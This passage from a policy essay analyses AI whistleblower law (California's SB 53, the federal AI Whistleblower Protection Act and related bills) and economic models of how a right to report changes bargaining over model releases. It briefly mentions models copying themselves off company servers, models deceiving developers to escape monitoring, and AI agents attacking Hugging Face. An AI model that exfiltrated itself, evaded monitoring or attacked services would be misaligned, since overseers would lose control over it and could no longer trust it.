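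It is unclear whether anyone has yet brought a retaliation claim under section 1107.1. The most relevant lawsuit concerns a dismissal in September 2025, more than three months before the section took effect. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Devin Kim, one of xAI's early engineers, sued the company and SpaceX in June 2026 for retaliation and wrongful discharge under California law. Kim says that an xAI co-founder fired him just before he was due to present to company leaders on AI safety.

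Kim alleges in his lawsuit that he repeatedly complained that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" that it would commit unlawful acts, from discrimination to the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction. The older law required employees to connect a safety concern to lawbreaking in some such way. Under section 1107.1, a covered employee with the same fear about weapons could report it simply as a danger. Later disputes may test the new section, perhaps including the case of three employees who say OpenAI fired them for speaking out about safety. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*).

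From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must send the legislature and the governor an annual report on the disclosures from covered employees that the office has reviewed. These reports should provide some official evidence, but the information will be anonymised and aggregated, so it may reveal little beyond how many people came forward and their broad concerns. The reports will also leave out concerns that companies settled internally because an employee could have gone to the state.

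## What the federal bills would add

SB 53 excludes contractors, and it protects reports of a danger that breaks no law only if the danger is catastrophic. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (AWPA), a U.S. Senate bill, would remove both limits and apply in every state. Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats, but it has not become law. Members of Congress have since drafted several broader bills on frontier AI, including two that would have overridden some of the duties under state law that safety staff can now use.

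### Protection under the AWPA

The bill forbids employers to dismiss, demote, threaten, blacklist or otherwise discriminate against a current or former employee or independent contractor because of a protected report. It defines an employer as anyone in commerce who pays the person for work. It sets no computing or revenue threshold, and protection does not depend on the person's duties. A contractor who tests models for a start-up would have the same rights as a safety researcher at OpenAI.

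A report must concern an "AI violation" or an "AI security vulnerability". An AI violation can be a breach of federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) thinks the bill's most important feature is that it covers such dangers.

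An AI security vulnerability is a lapse that could let someone acquire a state-of-the-art AI system by theft or other means. An engineer who reports one would not have to show that it broke a law or would hurt anyone, so staff who guard model weights would have the simplest case to make. The definition covers a hacker stealing a model more clearly than a model copying itself off the company's servers, because it requires that a person could acquire the technology. A report about an escaping model would probably have to rely on the danger clause.

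Workers may report to the Attorney General, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, any member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague who they reasonably believe can deal with the problem. They need only reasonably believe that the conduct qualifies, and they may go to the government without telling a supervisor first. Adding Congress helps safety staff because a committee can question executives in public about a danger even if the company has broken no law.

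The AWPA protects only a "lawful act", and the immunity in federal trade secret law does not clearly cover reports of a danger that breaks no law. A company might therefore argue that disclosing trade secrets in such a report was unlawful and that the AWPA does not protect it. A court might well reject that argument, since accepting it would defeat much of the bill's purpose, but adding a sentence to the bill that grants immunity for these disclosures would settle the matter.

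A worker who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department has not issued a final decision within 180 days, the worker may sue in federal court and have a jury hear the case. The bill borrows the department's procedure from the whistleblower law for airline workers, including the contributing-factor test. That law gives workers only 90 days to file a complaint. The AWPA's own time limits run to several years but apply only to lawsuits, so a worker who relied on them could miss the 90-day deadline.

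Workers who win would get reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes their legal fees. No contract could waive these rights or force workers into arbitration before they seek relief. The ban on forced arbitration, which SB 53 lacks, would probably give workers more leverage than the doubled pay.

| | SB 53 (section 1107.1) | AWPA |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
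| What they may report | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's transparency rules | A breach of federal law connected with AI, a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger, or a security lapse |
| To whom | The Attorney General, a federal authority, a supervisor, or a covered employee with authority to act | The Attorney General, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, any member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to act |
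| Remedy | Injunction before trial, legal fees, and remedies under other laws; companies may require arbitration | Reinstatement, double back pay, compensation and legal fees; a jury trial if the Labor Department is slow; no forced arbitration |

The AWPA would not offer whistleblowers financial awards. *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, explains that Congress typically offers such awards only when it sets standards for a whole industry, which it has not done for AI.

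### The employer's response to the danger

The law for federal employees protects a report of a substantial and specific danger, whatever the agency has done about it. The AWPA would also make protection depend on how the company responded. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, urge Congress to delete the words "failure to appropriately respond" from the bill. They wrote for the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a think tank. They found no precedent for the phrase in federal whistleblower law and expect courts to take years to settle its meaning, whereas courts have been interpreting the danger standard for three decades.

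They also object that a worker would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, while the company could cite any response, "however cosmetic", in its defence. Suppose a biosecurity tester finds that a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. The company adds a filter, which the tester defeats in ten minutes, and schedules the launch. To decide whether the law protects the tester's report, a court would have to consider whether the filter was an appropriate response, which is what the tester and management disagree about.

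The tester's burden would be somewhat lighter than Gitau and colleagues suggest. The bill covers conduct that the worker "reasonably believes" to be a violation, so the tester would need good grounds for thinking the filter inadequate but would not have to prove that it was.

Timing seems a more serious problem. When the tester first takes the results to a supervisor, the company has not yet had a chance to respond, so it can hardly have failed to respond appropriately. A court that read the bill literally could leave this first warning unprotected, even though an early warning is the most likely to change the decision.

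The phrase may have a sensible purpose. Frontier developers regularly find dangerous capabilities and deal with many of them, and the sponsors may not have wanted every finding to become grounds for a report to Congress. They could prevent that by applying the condition only to reports made outside the company. Gitau and colleagues see no clear benefit in the phrase and would drop it.

### Other proposed amendments

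Gitau and colleagues support the bill as it stands but suggest more than a dozen changes. One would protect outside evaluators, who often test models under a partnership with the developer instead of a paid contract. Their researchers work for the evaluator, so the AWPA would not protect them from the developer. The amendment would cover any person or organisation that has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. A developer that cut off an evaluator for warning a regulator could then face a lawsuit. Safety staff would benefit indirectly, since it is harder for a company to bury a result that outsiders also have and can safely report.

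Another amendment would explicitly add equity to the back-pay clause. Equity makes up much of the pay at frontier companies. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at Anthropic, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. Courts have not settled whether back pay includes unvested equity. If it does not, doubling the cash portion would give an engineer roughly what the company should have paid anyway.

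Money cannot fully protect workers whose right to live in the United States depends on their employer. Many frontier AI staff hold H-1B or similar visas, and the AWPA does not mention immigration status. Under the proposed change, an employer that withdrew a worker's visa petition because of a protected report would be retaliating. A worker who made a credible case would get work authorisation and a stay of removal for up to two years, renewable while the complaint was pending. Workers need this protection well before a final ruling because winning gives them little influence if they have already left the country.

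The AWPA also contains no fine for retaliation. Gitau and colleagues propose letting the Labor Department fine an organisation up to 1% of its worldwide annual revenue for each violation. For a company with revenue of $5 billion, the maximum would be $50 million, or 5,000 times California's civil penalty for retaliation. They also propose making wilful retaliation a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the victim had reported a substantial and specific danger. Most retaliation against safety staff would probably fall under the five-year maximum, because their job is to report dangers. Gitau and colleagues expect few prosecutions but want the threat of one to deter individual managers. The threat probably would deter them, though including prison terms could also reduce support for the bill.

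Another amendment would presume that any punishment within 90 days of a protected report was retaliation, unless the employer proved otherwise. It copies a California statute, SB 497. For most workers, the presumption would lapse after three months. But safety staff report dangers routinely, so almost any demotion would come within 90 days of a protected report. The presumption would help them more than most workers, and companies would have good reason to fight it.

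Gitau and colleagues also want the bill to cover reports of violations of state AI laws, workers who help a colleague make a report, and workers who refuse an order they reasonably believe to be illegal. They would forbid nondisclosure agreements that discourage reporting, as the Securities and Exchange Commission already does in finance. They also ask for injunctions that keep a worker in the job during a case. This request is less pressing because the airline procedure lets the Labor Department order temporary reinstatement once it finds reasonable cause. However, that order comes only after an investigation, and a launch may happen before then.

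The last proposal would protect some disclosures to the press or the public. Workers could go public if official channels had failed to act within a reasonable time, if the danger was imminent and serious, or if they reasonably believed that using those channels would be futile or would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence. They still could not disclose classified information. Federal employees already have some protection for public disclosure, although Gitau and colleagues call direct public disclosure unprecedented in the United States. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled for an air marshal who had told a reporter about cuts to security on flights.

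As long as regulators have few powers over a lawful release, a right to go public could strengthen safety staff more than any of the other amendments. Executives who don't fear a regulator may still fear bad publicity. This right would also carry the largest risk for companies, because a worker with a reasonable but mistaken belief could publish trade secrets before any official had checked the claim.

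### The bill's progress and its rivals

The Senate referred the AWPA to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, although Sen. Chuck Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups, including the National Whistleblower Center, wrote to the committee's chair in support. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had led efforts in Congress to stop states from regulating AI, introduced the companion bill in the House.

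According to Sayidali and colleagues, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons sought faster passage in June 2026 by offering nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence authorization bill, which Congress treats as must-pass legislation. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. They also praised the amendment for extending protection to contractors, but the AWPA already covered them.

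The Congressional Record (2026) for 24 June lists the proposal as amendment 6115, which the Senate "ordered to lie on the table". This means the amendment had not failed and senators could call it up later. But senators submitted more than 200 amendments to the defence bill that day, and most such amendments never get a vote of their own. It is unclear whether this one got any further.

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had meanwhile released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. The Institute for Law & AI describes it as the product of months of negotiation, during which Obernolte looked for a Democrat who would accept limits on state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported its release in early June. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft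 could preempt state laws for frontier developers, meaning that federal law would displace them.

In return, the draft offered whistleblower protections, which the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists alongside transparency duties and independent verification. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the whistleblower title the draft's "best-thought-out provision". It covered the whole industry, and workers could not waive their rights. It also had no expiry date, so the protections would have outlasted the three-year limit on state laws.

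On 23 July 2026 Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that it would set uniform national standards for transparency, audits, incident reporting and risk assessment. *Congress moves at tech pace* found "not one word" of the earlier whistleblower title in the bill. The post describes the omission as odd because the bill would create a confidential channel through which any member of the public could report a safety incident. An employee could use the channel, but the bill would not stop their employer from firing them for it.

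### Federal protection without state duties

The AWPA has no clause that displaces state law, so by itself it would add to what California provides. A broader federal law could both protect staff and cancel state duties. Whether staff would then have more influence depends largely on which federal duties replaced the state ones.

A large developer that skips a test it promised in its framework now breaks SB 53, and section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports it. If Congress cancelled SB 53's transparency rules without replacing them, skipping the test might no longer be illegal. The AWPA would still protect an employee who could connect the skipped test to a substantial and specific danger, but the official who received the report would have no rule to enforce, so the company could more easily ignore the complaint.

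That would probably be a bad exchange for a researcher in San Francisco. A contractor, or an employee in a state that protects only reports of illegality and has no frontier AI law, has much less to lose and would probably gain. In December 2025, a coalition of whistleblower groups supported the AWPA and opposed preemption in the same letter.

The Great American AI Act was a better bargain than this simple exchange because it would also have created federal duties. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the act's definition of a critical safety incident did not require actual harm. Under that definition, OpenAI might have had to report the agents' attack on Hugging Face, which fell below California's threshold. An employee who revealed that a company had concealed such an incident would have been reporting a violation of federal law, which section 1102.5 also covers.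 However, the draft omitted incidents in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, which California includes.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act was worse for staff, though California employees would have kept much of their protection. The bill would have preempted state law only on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, leaving general state law in force. Section 1102.5 would therefore probably have survived and protected reports that a company had broken the new federal rules. Section 1107.1 was less certain to survive. A ban on retaliation is not obviously a transparency rule, but the sponsors' summary listed SB 53 among the laws the bill would override, and a company could have argued that the anonymous internal channel was a form of incident reporting.

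New York and Illinois already protect reports of a substantial and specific danger regardless of how the employer responded, so on that point the AWPA would be narrower than either state's law. The European Union's Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, protects reports of breaches of certain EU laws, and from 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Act extends that protection to reports of breaches of the AI Act itself. Protecting only reports of illegality leaves American safety staff exposed, but it works better in Europe because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Releasing a dangerous model without adequate safeguards can therefore be a reportable breach. The directive also protects public disclosure under conditions much like those Gitau and colleagues propose.

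### Officials who could block a release

By December 2026, support in Congress for preempting state laws had weakened. Hashim and colleagues compare three bills: a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a draft from two House Democrats and a Republican. None would displace stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues do not mention whistleblower clauses in any of the three, but the bills may still contain them.

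The bills could give safety staff more influence even without such clauses. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Researchers could then warn an official who can stop a release, whereas the AWPA mainly protects them after they give a warning. Executives who overruled the safety team would risk losing the product, which would cost the company far more than any back-pay award. The two kinds of law would work best together, because the regulator would still need someone to tell it what the company's own tests found.

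The choice of evaluator would also affect what staff could safely say. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. If the AWPA also passed, these evaluators would probably count as regulatory officials, so a researcher could safely take a concern to them. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts rely on independent verification organisations. If these are private bodies, neither the AWPA nor California law would clearly protect a researcher who spoke to them without the company's permission, even though the verifiers might be best able to understand the problem. Congress could close this gap by adding official verifiers to the list of permitted recipients.

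Supporters of stricter regulation have put enforceable standards first. In the September letter, ARI and its co-signatories asked for binding standards, mandatory independent audits and a federal floor that states could exceed. They listed whistleblower protections only among other measures that "deserve Congress's attention". These priorities are reasonable if Congress acts quickly, but most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect until 18 months after it passed. A ban on retaliation could protect staff much sooner because it needs no new regulator or technical standard.

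## How a right to report could change bargaining inside a company: the theory

A ban on retaliation can influence a release only by changing what executives expect to happen if they refuse a request from safety staff. Economists have modelled this kind of influence for decades, mostly to study fraud, and their models help show when a right to report should matter inside an AI company.

### Exit, voice and threat points

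In the 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people can respond when an organisation is getting worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change things, which he called voice. In a later essay of the same name, Hirschman explained that the book treated exit as generally involving no sacrifice, unless the person felt loyalty, while voice usually took time, effort and perhaps money.

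Employees of an AI company can lose a lot by either leaving (exit) or objecting (voice). A researcher who resigns may give up unvested equity, and one who keeps objecting may lose the job. Resigning also takes the objector out of the next dispute, which some managers might welcome. Whistleblower protection makes objecting less risky and lets employees take their concerns outside the company while keeping their jobs. Some staff may already have found it easy to object. Hirschman notes that the burden of voice can turn into a benefit, and a person who joined a company to make its models safer may regard arguing about a release as the point of the job.

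A company doesn't have to listen when its employees speak up. How much they can gain by bargaining depends on the threat point, which is what each side gets if talks fail. In the mathematician John Nash's 1950 model of bargaining, two sides with equal bargaining power each get what they would have had without a deal, plus half of the extra value the deal creates. Suppose a house is worth $400,000 to a buyer, and the owner could otherwise sell it for $300,000. They settle on $350,000. If a rival then offers the owner $360,000, the price rises to $380,000, even though the rival never gets the house.

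A right to report could give a researcher more bargaining power. Without it, a company can reject the researcher's request for a delay and launch on schedule, as it wanted. If the researcher might report to the state, refusing becomes less attractive, and the company may concede something to prevent a report, so the right could have an effect even if nobody ever uses it.

### Formal and real authority

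Safety staff can also have influence without making threats, because they know more than the people who decide. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss with formal authority can always overrule a subordinate, but often won't if the subordinate is much better informed and wants roughly the same things.

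In their model, the boss has probability E of learning how the possible projects would turn out, and the subordinate has probability e. An informed boss picks their own preferred project. An uninformed boss approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, for fear of choosing something worse. The subordinate therefore controls the decision with probability (1 − E)e. In a hypothetical case where an executive understood the test results 50% of the time and the safety team understood them 80% of the time, the team would control 40% of decisions.

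Aghion and Tirole show that overload and urgency increase a subordinate's real authority by leaving the boss less time to investigate. Urgency probably doesn't help safety staff in the same way. In their model, a boss who knows nothing and hears nothing useful from subordinates prefers to do nothing, but an executive facing a launch date may be willing to release an AI model without understanding its test results. In the most serious disputes, the executive has also likely studied the evidence and disagrees with the safety staff, and then whoever has formal authority decides.

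Aghion and Tirole add that a contract, a company's charter, custom or the law can give a subordinate the right to make particular decisions. US law doesn't give safety staff the right to decide on a release, but whistleblower law gives them a smaller right, to decide whether certain test results go to the government. How much influence this gives them over the release depends on what the company would lose if they reported the results.

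### A simple model of a disputed release

Suppose a safety researcher asks a company to postpone a release, and the executives would rather not. Four quantities matter:

- D, the cost to the company of the delay;
- c, the cost to the researcher of reporting, including lost work, legal fees and damaged friendships;
- p, the probability that a report has consequences for the company;
- L, the company's loss if it does.

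The company gives way only if two conditions hold. First, the threat of a report must be credible, meaning that the researcher would prefer reporting to silence if the company refused. This requires the researcher's gain from reporting, such as a safer launch or a clear conscience, to outweigh c. Second, the company's expected loss from a report, pL, must exceed D.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the delay costs $40 million (D) and p is 0.2. If the only possible consequence is a $1 million fine, the maximum for one violation of SB 53's transparency rules, the expected loss is $200,000 and the company releases the model. It would do so even if the fine were certain. If the report could instead lead to $500 million in losses from lawsuits, bad publicity and lost trust, the expected loss is $100 million and delay is cheaper. With these values of D and p, L has to exceed $200 million before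 the company has any reason to give way.

Whistleblower protection lowers c, so it directly affects only the first condition. The second condition depends mainly on who receives the report and what they can do. Even perfect protection would not secure a four-week delay in the example with the fine. But it could decide the outcome in the example with the lawsuits, because the company already has plenty to fear from a report and the only uncertainty is whether anyone will make one.

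Executives seldom know for certain whether the researcher would report. Let q be their estimate of the probability. The expected loss from refusing is then q × p × L, which in the second example is q times $100 million, and the company should delay if q is above 0.4. If protection raises q from 0.2 to 0.6, the expected loss rises from $20 million to $60 million, and delaying becomes the company's best decision before anyone has contacted the state.

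A company can usually choose a shorter delay, too. If the $40 million is the cost of a four-week delay, at $10 million a week, a company with an expected loss of $20 million would accept a delay of up to two weeks if that satisfied the researcher. An expected loss of $200,000 would justify a delay of about three hours.

A company can't get a binding promise of silence in exchange for a concession, because SB 53 bars contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports. A researcher who wins a two-week delay could still go to the Attorney General in the third week. The delay protects the company only to the extent that it removes the reason for reporting, for instance because engineers use the time to fix the safeguard. The ban therefore has the useful side effect of giving the company little reason to offer cosmetic concessions.

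The bargaining model leaves out the damage from an accident itself. A company that expects its AI model to cause a disaster has good reason to delay even without pressure from staff. Staff leverage matters when the company thinks an accident is less likely than the researcher does, or when most of the damage would fall on other people.

### Can protection make up for weak regulation?

Where regulation is weak, whistleblower protection could plausibly substitute for it. Employees would inform authorities, courts and directors who would otherwise know nothing, and this would discipline the company even without detailed safety rules. It is also plausible that protection only complements regulation and does almost nothing by itself, because whoever receives a report must be able to act on it.

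The model favours the second view because it multiplies q by pL. Protection raises q, and the effect of a higher q is proportional to pL, so protection has almost no effect if pL is close to zero.

However, p should measure only how much the report raises the chance of consequences. If inspectors in one industry would catch a problem 70% of the time without a report and 80% of the time with one, the report adds 10 percentage points. In an industry with no inspectors, a report might raise the chance from zero to 20%, which is twice the increase, even though the authorities there are much less effective.

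Regulation can be weak because officials know little or because they have few powers. Protected reporting can make up for a lack of knowledge, but it is worth less when officials have little power to act on what they learn. American regulators of frontier AI know little and have few powers, so it can seem obvious to some people that weak regulation makes protected reporting more valuable, and to others that it makes it less valuable.

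Supporters of the substitute view therefore need a source for the $500 million other than AI safety law. General laws on public nuisance and unfair business practices are one possible source, and customers, insurers and investors may also react to what a report reveals. Directors can act without any outside sanction. Iwasaki (2025) models the relationship between internal and external reporting, and treats internal reports as prevention, because they remove the opportunity for wrongdoing, and external reports as deterrence, because they bring the threat of sanctions. A director persuaded by the researcher can postpone a launch even if releasing the model would be legal.

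Most of these losses happen only if somebody learns of the danger, and customers and investors learn nothing from a confidential report to the Attorney General. SB 53 does not protect an employee who tells them directly. The Attorney General has to understand the report, find a legal basis for acting and then act publicly, and p is the chance that all three happen. If each step had a 60% chance of success given the one before it, p would be about 0.22.

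The United Kingdom's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects whistleblowers but doesn't require regulators to act on their concerns, as Savage and Hyde (2014) note in *The response to whistleblowing by regulators*. They used freedom of information requests to study how 48 national regulators and 408 local authorities handled disclosures. Krügel and Uhl (2023) warn in *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* that reporting channels inside companies may do harm if reports don't lead to proper sanctions.

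The complement view seems stronger when a researcher reports a danger that breaks no law, because the official then has to improvise a legal theory. The substitute view is stronger when the report shows that a company misled the public or skipped a test it had promised to run. The underlying rules are still limited in those cases, but they give the official a reason to open an investigation, which can cost the company far more than the resulting fine.

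### How readily regulators should act on reports

If regulators acted on every report, they might receive none, so this policy might not give safety staff the most leverage. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) shows why reports might stop. In its model, a regulator wants to rely on a monitor, such as an employee, to identify a wrongdoer. The wrongdoer can threaten to punish the monitor if the regulator intervenes. If the regulator intervenes only after a report, intervention reveals that the monitor reported. The wrongdoer can therefore threaten punishment specifically for reporting, and the monitor stays silent.

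A less responsive regulator gives the monitor some protection, because an investigation is then weaker evidence that someone reported the company. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company puts the chance that an employee has reported it at 20%. The regulator investigates 60% of reported companies and 30% of the rest, perhaps through random audits. A company under investigation should then think it only one-third likely that an employee reported it. But a report also has less effect, since it now raises the chance of an investigation by 30 percentage points instead of 100.

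This remedy suits AI safety staff poorly. California's Attorney General does not routinely inspect AI companies, so an investigation into an unreleased model would strongly suggest that an insider had reported it, and only a handful of people may have run the relevant tests. A researcher who wants to influence a launch also has to object openly, and random auditing can't then hide that they are the likely source. They depend instead on the ban on retaliation, which deters punishment only when the employee has a reasonable chance of proving it.

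Heyes and Kapur, in *An economic model of whistle-blower policy* (2009), likewise find that the best policy generally neither imposes the largest possible penalties nor routinely pursues complaints. The right policy depends on why employees report, and psychologists have competing theories about that. An employee who wants a clear conscience may report regardless of how the regulator responds, but one who wants to prevent an accident has little reason to contact a regulator that ignores complaints.

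Larger penalties can also discourage some staff from reporting. Many AI staff own equity in their employer, so they would bear part of a $500 million loss to the company, and a researcher who only wants two more weeks of testing may not want to do the company that much damage. Raising L gives the company more reason to avoid a report, but it can also raise c and make a report less likely.

Protection can also lower p if it brings in so many weak reports that officials stop reading them carefully. Casey and Niblett argue in *Noise Reduction* that a good whistleblowing mechanism has to produce high-quality information that would otherwise get lost among low-quality reports. When someone risks their career to make a report, the risk is some evidence that they mean it. Protection weakens that evidence, though probably not by much at a frontier company, where even a protected report can ruin working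 relationships.

### Influence without a threat

Managers can take the possibility of an outside report into account even if no one threatens to make one. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How External Whistleblower Rewards Affect Internal Reporting* (2018), which summarises an earlier version of Iwasaki's research, many employees first raise a concern internally and go to an outside agency only if the company fails to address it. The post calls the prospect of that second step an effective deterrent to corporate crime. A manager who knows this pattern may therefore handle the first internal complaint more carefully.

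Iwasaki also finds that larger rewards for outside reports can increase internal reporting by strengthening the threat behind an internal complaint, but that an excessive reward tempts employees to skip the internal complaint and go straight to the agency. This would be bad for safety staff who want to change a decision before launch. Neither SB 53 nor the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act offers a reward, so both avoid this problem but leave employees with a weaker threat.

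A written objection can change a company's calculation even if no one outside the company ever sees it. After an accident, injured people may sue, and their lawyers can demand internal documents. If an employee predicted the accident in a memo, the company will find it much harder to call the harm unforeseeable. If an accident has a 1% chance of happening and the memo would add $1 billion to the resulting damages, writing it adds $10 million to the expected cost of releasing the model. Whistleblower law did not create this legal risk, but staff who have protection take less personal risk when they write the memo and state their concerns plainly.

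The same logic applies to SB 53's quarterly reports to directors, who can no longer claim they didn't know about a problem once it has been reported to them. Delaware law, which governs the boards of many large American companies, lets shareholders sue directors who knowingly ignored signs that their company was breaking the law. Such suits are hard to win, and they are poorly suited to a release that is dangerous but lawful. But directors also care about their reputations, and some will ask management questions simply because they received a report.

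### The legal danger of an explicit threat

A homeowner can tell a buyer about a rival's offer, but a researcher who tells their company they might report it may commit a crime, or at least lose the law's protection.

*Stenehjem v. Sareen* (2014), a California case, shows that threatening to report an employer can backfire in a negotiation. Jerome Stenehjem had a defamation claim against a former employer, Akon, and its chief executive, Surya Sareen. According to an extract from the court's opinion in Shaw Law Group's *Court of Appeal* (2014), Stenehjem emailed a settlement demand that mentioned a possible qui tam suit, in which a private person sues on the government's behalf over fraud. Sareen countersued for extortion. The Court of Appeal held that the demand was extortionate because Stenehjem had threatened to expose criminal activity unless the company paid. Ellis and Pizzutelli, in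 *Pay Me, Or Else…*, call the ruling an encouraging development for employers and a warning to employees who negotiate with veiled threats.

A researcher who asks for two more weeks of testing is in a very different position from Stenehjem, because the researcher gains no money from the delay. California's extortion law covers obtaining property or something else of value through fear, and a court might well decide that a safety test is neither. But mentioning the Attorney General while negotiating a promotion or severance package would be much closer to Stenehjem's email, and a researcher could easily mix the two requests in an angry meeting.

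An employee's threat to report a danger may be lawful but still not protected from retaliation. New York's law covers such threats, but SB 53's section 1107.1 mentions only disclosure itself (FindLaw). Section 1102.5 also forbids retaliation by an employer who believes that an employee may disclose a violation of law (FindLaw, *California Code, Labor Code*). A company therefore breaks the law if it fires an engineer to prevent a report of an illegal act, even if the engineer has not yet told anyone.

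No such clause covers a researcher who worries about a catastrophic but lawful danger. But telling a supervisor about the danger is itself a protected disclosure, which narrows the gap. A researcher who emails the evidence to a supervisor without mentioning the state is protected by statute, avoids any suggestion of extortion, and can rely on the executives to realize that a report to the state might follow.

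### How companies could respond

Besides delaying, a company could reduce its expected loss from a report by making the report less likely, less informed or less persuasive. Some of these options cost far less than $40 million.

A company could pay a potential reporter to keep quiet. In *Whistle-Blowing and Incentives in Firms*, Friebel and Guriev (2012) model a top manager who plans to overstate earnings and may bribe a division manager who might have evidence of it. Because a division manager is more likely to have the evidence when the division is doing badly, the prospect of a bribe rewards poor performance. A safety researcher's leverage could likewise bring them a promotion or a larger equity grant without delaying the model's release. The company could not enforce a promise of silence about something the researcher has a legal right to report, but gratitude and unvested shares might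 still keep the researcher quiet.

The company can also tell staff less. *Leaks, disclosures and internal communication* (Banerjee, Hu and Kim, 2024) models a manager who can divert company cash for private benefit and an employee who can leak the manager's messages to the market. The employee needs accurate messages to do useful work. In the model, bigger rewards for leaking lead the manager to divert less cash but also to distort those messages. If good internal coordination matters enough to the firm, there is a point beyond which stronger incentives for leaking lower the firm's value.

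Banerjee and colleagues also describe a 2023 model by Nan and Zheng that is closer to product safety. In the model, a manager who discovers a defect chooses whether to tell an employee, who can fix it or blow the whistle. If the incentives to blow the whistle are very strong, the manager keeps the defect secret and it goes unfixed.

These models concern rewards, and a law that only bans retaliation should provoke a milder reaction. They also assume that information starts with the manager, whereas safety staff often discover the danger themselves. To keep them ignorant, a company would have to restrict which AI models they could test, split the results among several teams, or have the findings delivered by phone. SB 53 limits this somewhat by making large developers publish summaries of their risk assessments, so someone has to carry out the assessments and write them down. Banerjee and colleagues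 find that when mandatory disclosure is more informative, the market relies less on leaks, which avoids much of the harm that incentives to leak do to internal communication.

Companies may also become more careful about whom they hire. De Mot and Mungan (2024), in *Whistle‐blowing and the incentive to hire*, study how whistleblower rewards distort hiring and so reduce productivity. An AI company could pass over an excellent evaluator who has signed an open letter and hire a slightly weaker one who never has. The rejected candidate would rarely learn the reason and would find it very hard to prove.

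The company's countermove with the widest effect is probably to exclude safety staff from decisions, because this reduces their real authority. In the earlier example, the safety team controlled 40% of decisions because it understood the test results 80% of the time. If the company restricted the team's access so that it understood them only 40% of the time, its share would fall to 20%. A right to report is mainly useful in the rare dispute serious enough to justify using it, while staff use their real authority in every meeting about thresholds, filters and test schedules. The law could therefore help them win a major dispute, but they could still lose influence over many smaller decisions if executives stopped inviting them to those meetings.

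The law treats these responses differently depending on when the company adopts them. If a researcher reports a danger and loses access to the test server a week later, the company must justify the change under the contributing-factor test. If the company cites security and restricts everybody's access before any dispute begins, an employee has no protected report to connect the restriction to. The main restraint on such a policy is that the company would have to build and release its models with fewer of the people most likely to notice a dangerous flaw.

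## What laboratory experiments show about protecting whistleblowers

In the bargaining model, an employee's influence depends on how likely they are to report and how likely officials are to act. Both are hard to measure inside a company because outsiders learn only of misconduct that someone exposed. If reports fall after a new law takes effect, the reason may be that employees are too frightened to use it or that managers have stopped misbehaving.

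Economists can separate these explanations by paying volunteers to play a game in a laboratory. One participant plays a manager who can earn extra money by harming somebody else. Another plays an employee who sees what the manager did and can report it. Some games add a prosecutor, who decides whether to investigate. The experimenters give employees legal protection in some groups but not others, then compare how people behave. They often ask employees to decide in advance what they would do if the manager misbehaved and if the manager behaved well. The second answer shows who would make an unfounded report.

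### Protection and unfounded reports

In *Whistleblower Protection*, Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2018) ran such a game with 600 participants, nearly all students at the University of Hamburg. Each played 30 rounds in groups of four that changed every round. Each group had an employer, an employee, a prosecutor and a bystander, who made no decisions but lost points if the employer misbehaved. Participants earned €21 on average.

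Employers gained 50 points from misconduct but were fined 60 if an investigation uncovered it. Employees earned a wage of 40 points, or nothing if dismissed, and were not paid for reporting. In each round, the computer made the employee either productive, worth 80 points to the employer, or unproductive, worth 30. A replacement was worth 70, so employers had a financial reason to keep productive employees and dismiss unproductive ones, whether or not the employees had reported anything.

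The prosecutor knew only whether the employee had reported. If the employer had misbehaved, the prosecutor lost 10 points by investigating and 20 by doing nothing. If the employer was innocent, the prosecutor lost 20 points by investigating and none by doing nothing. A prosecutor who cared only about points should therefore have investigated when the chance of misconduct was above two-thirds.

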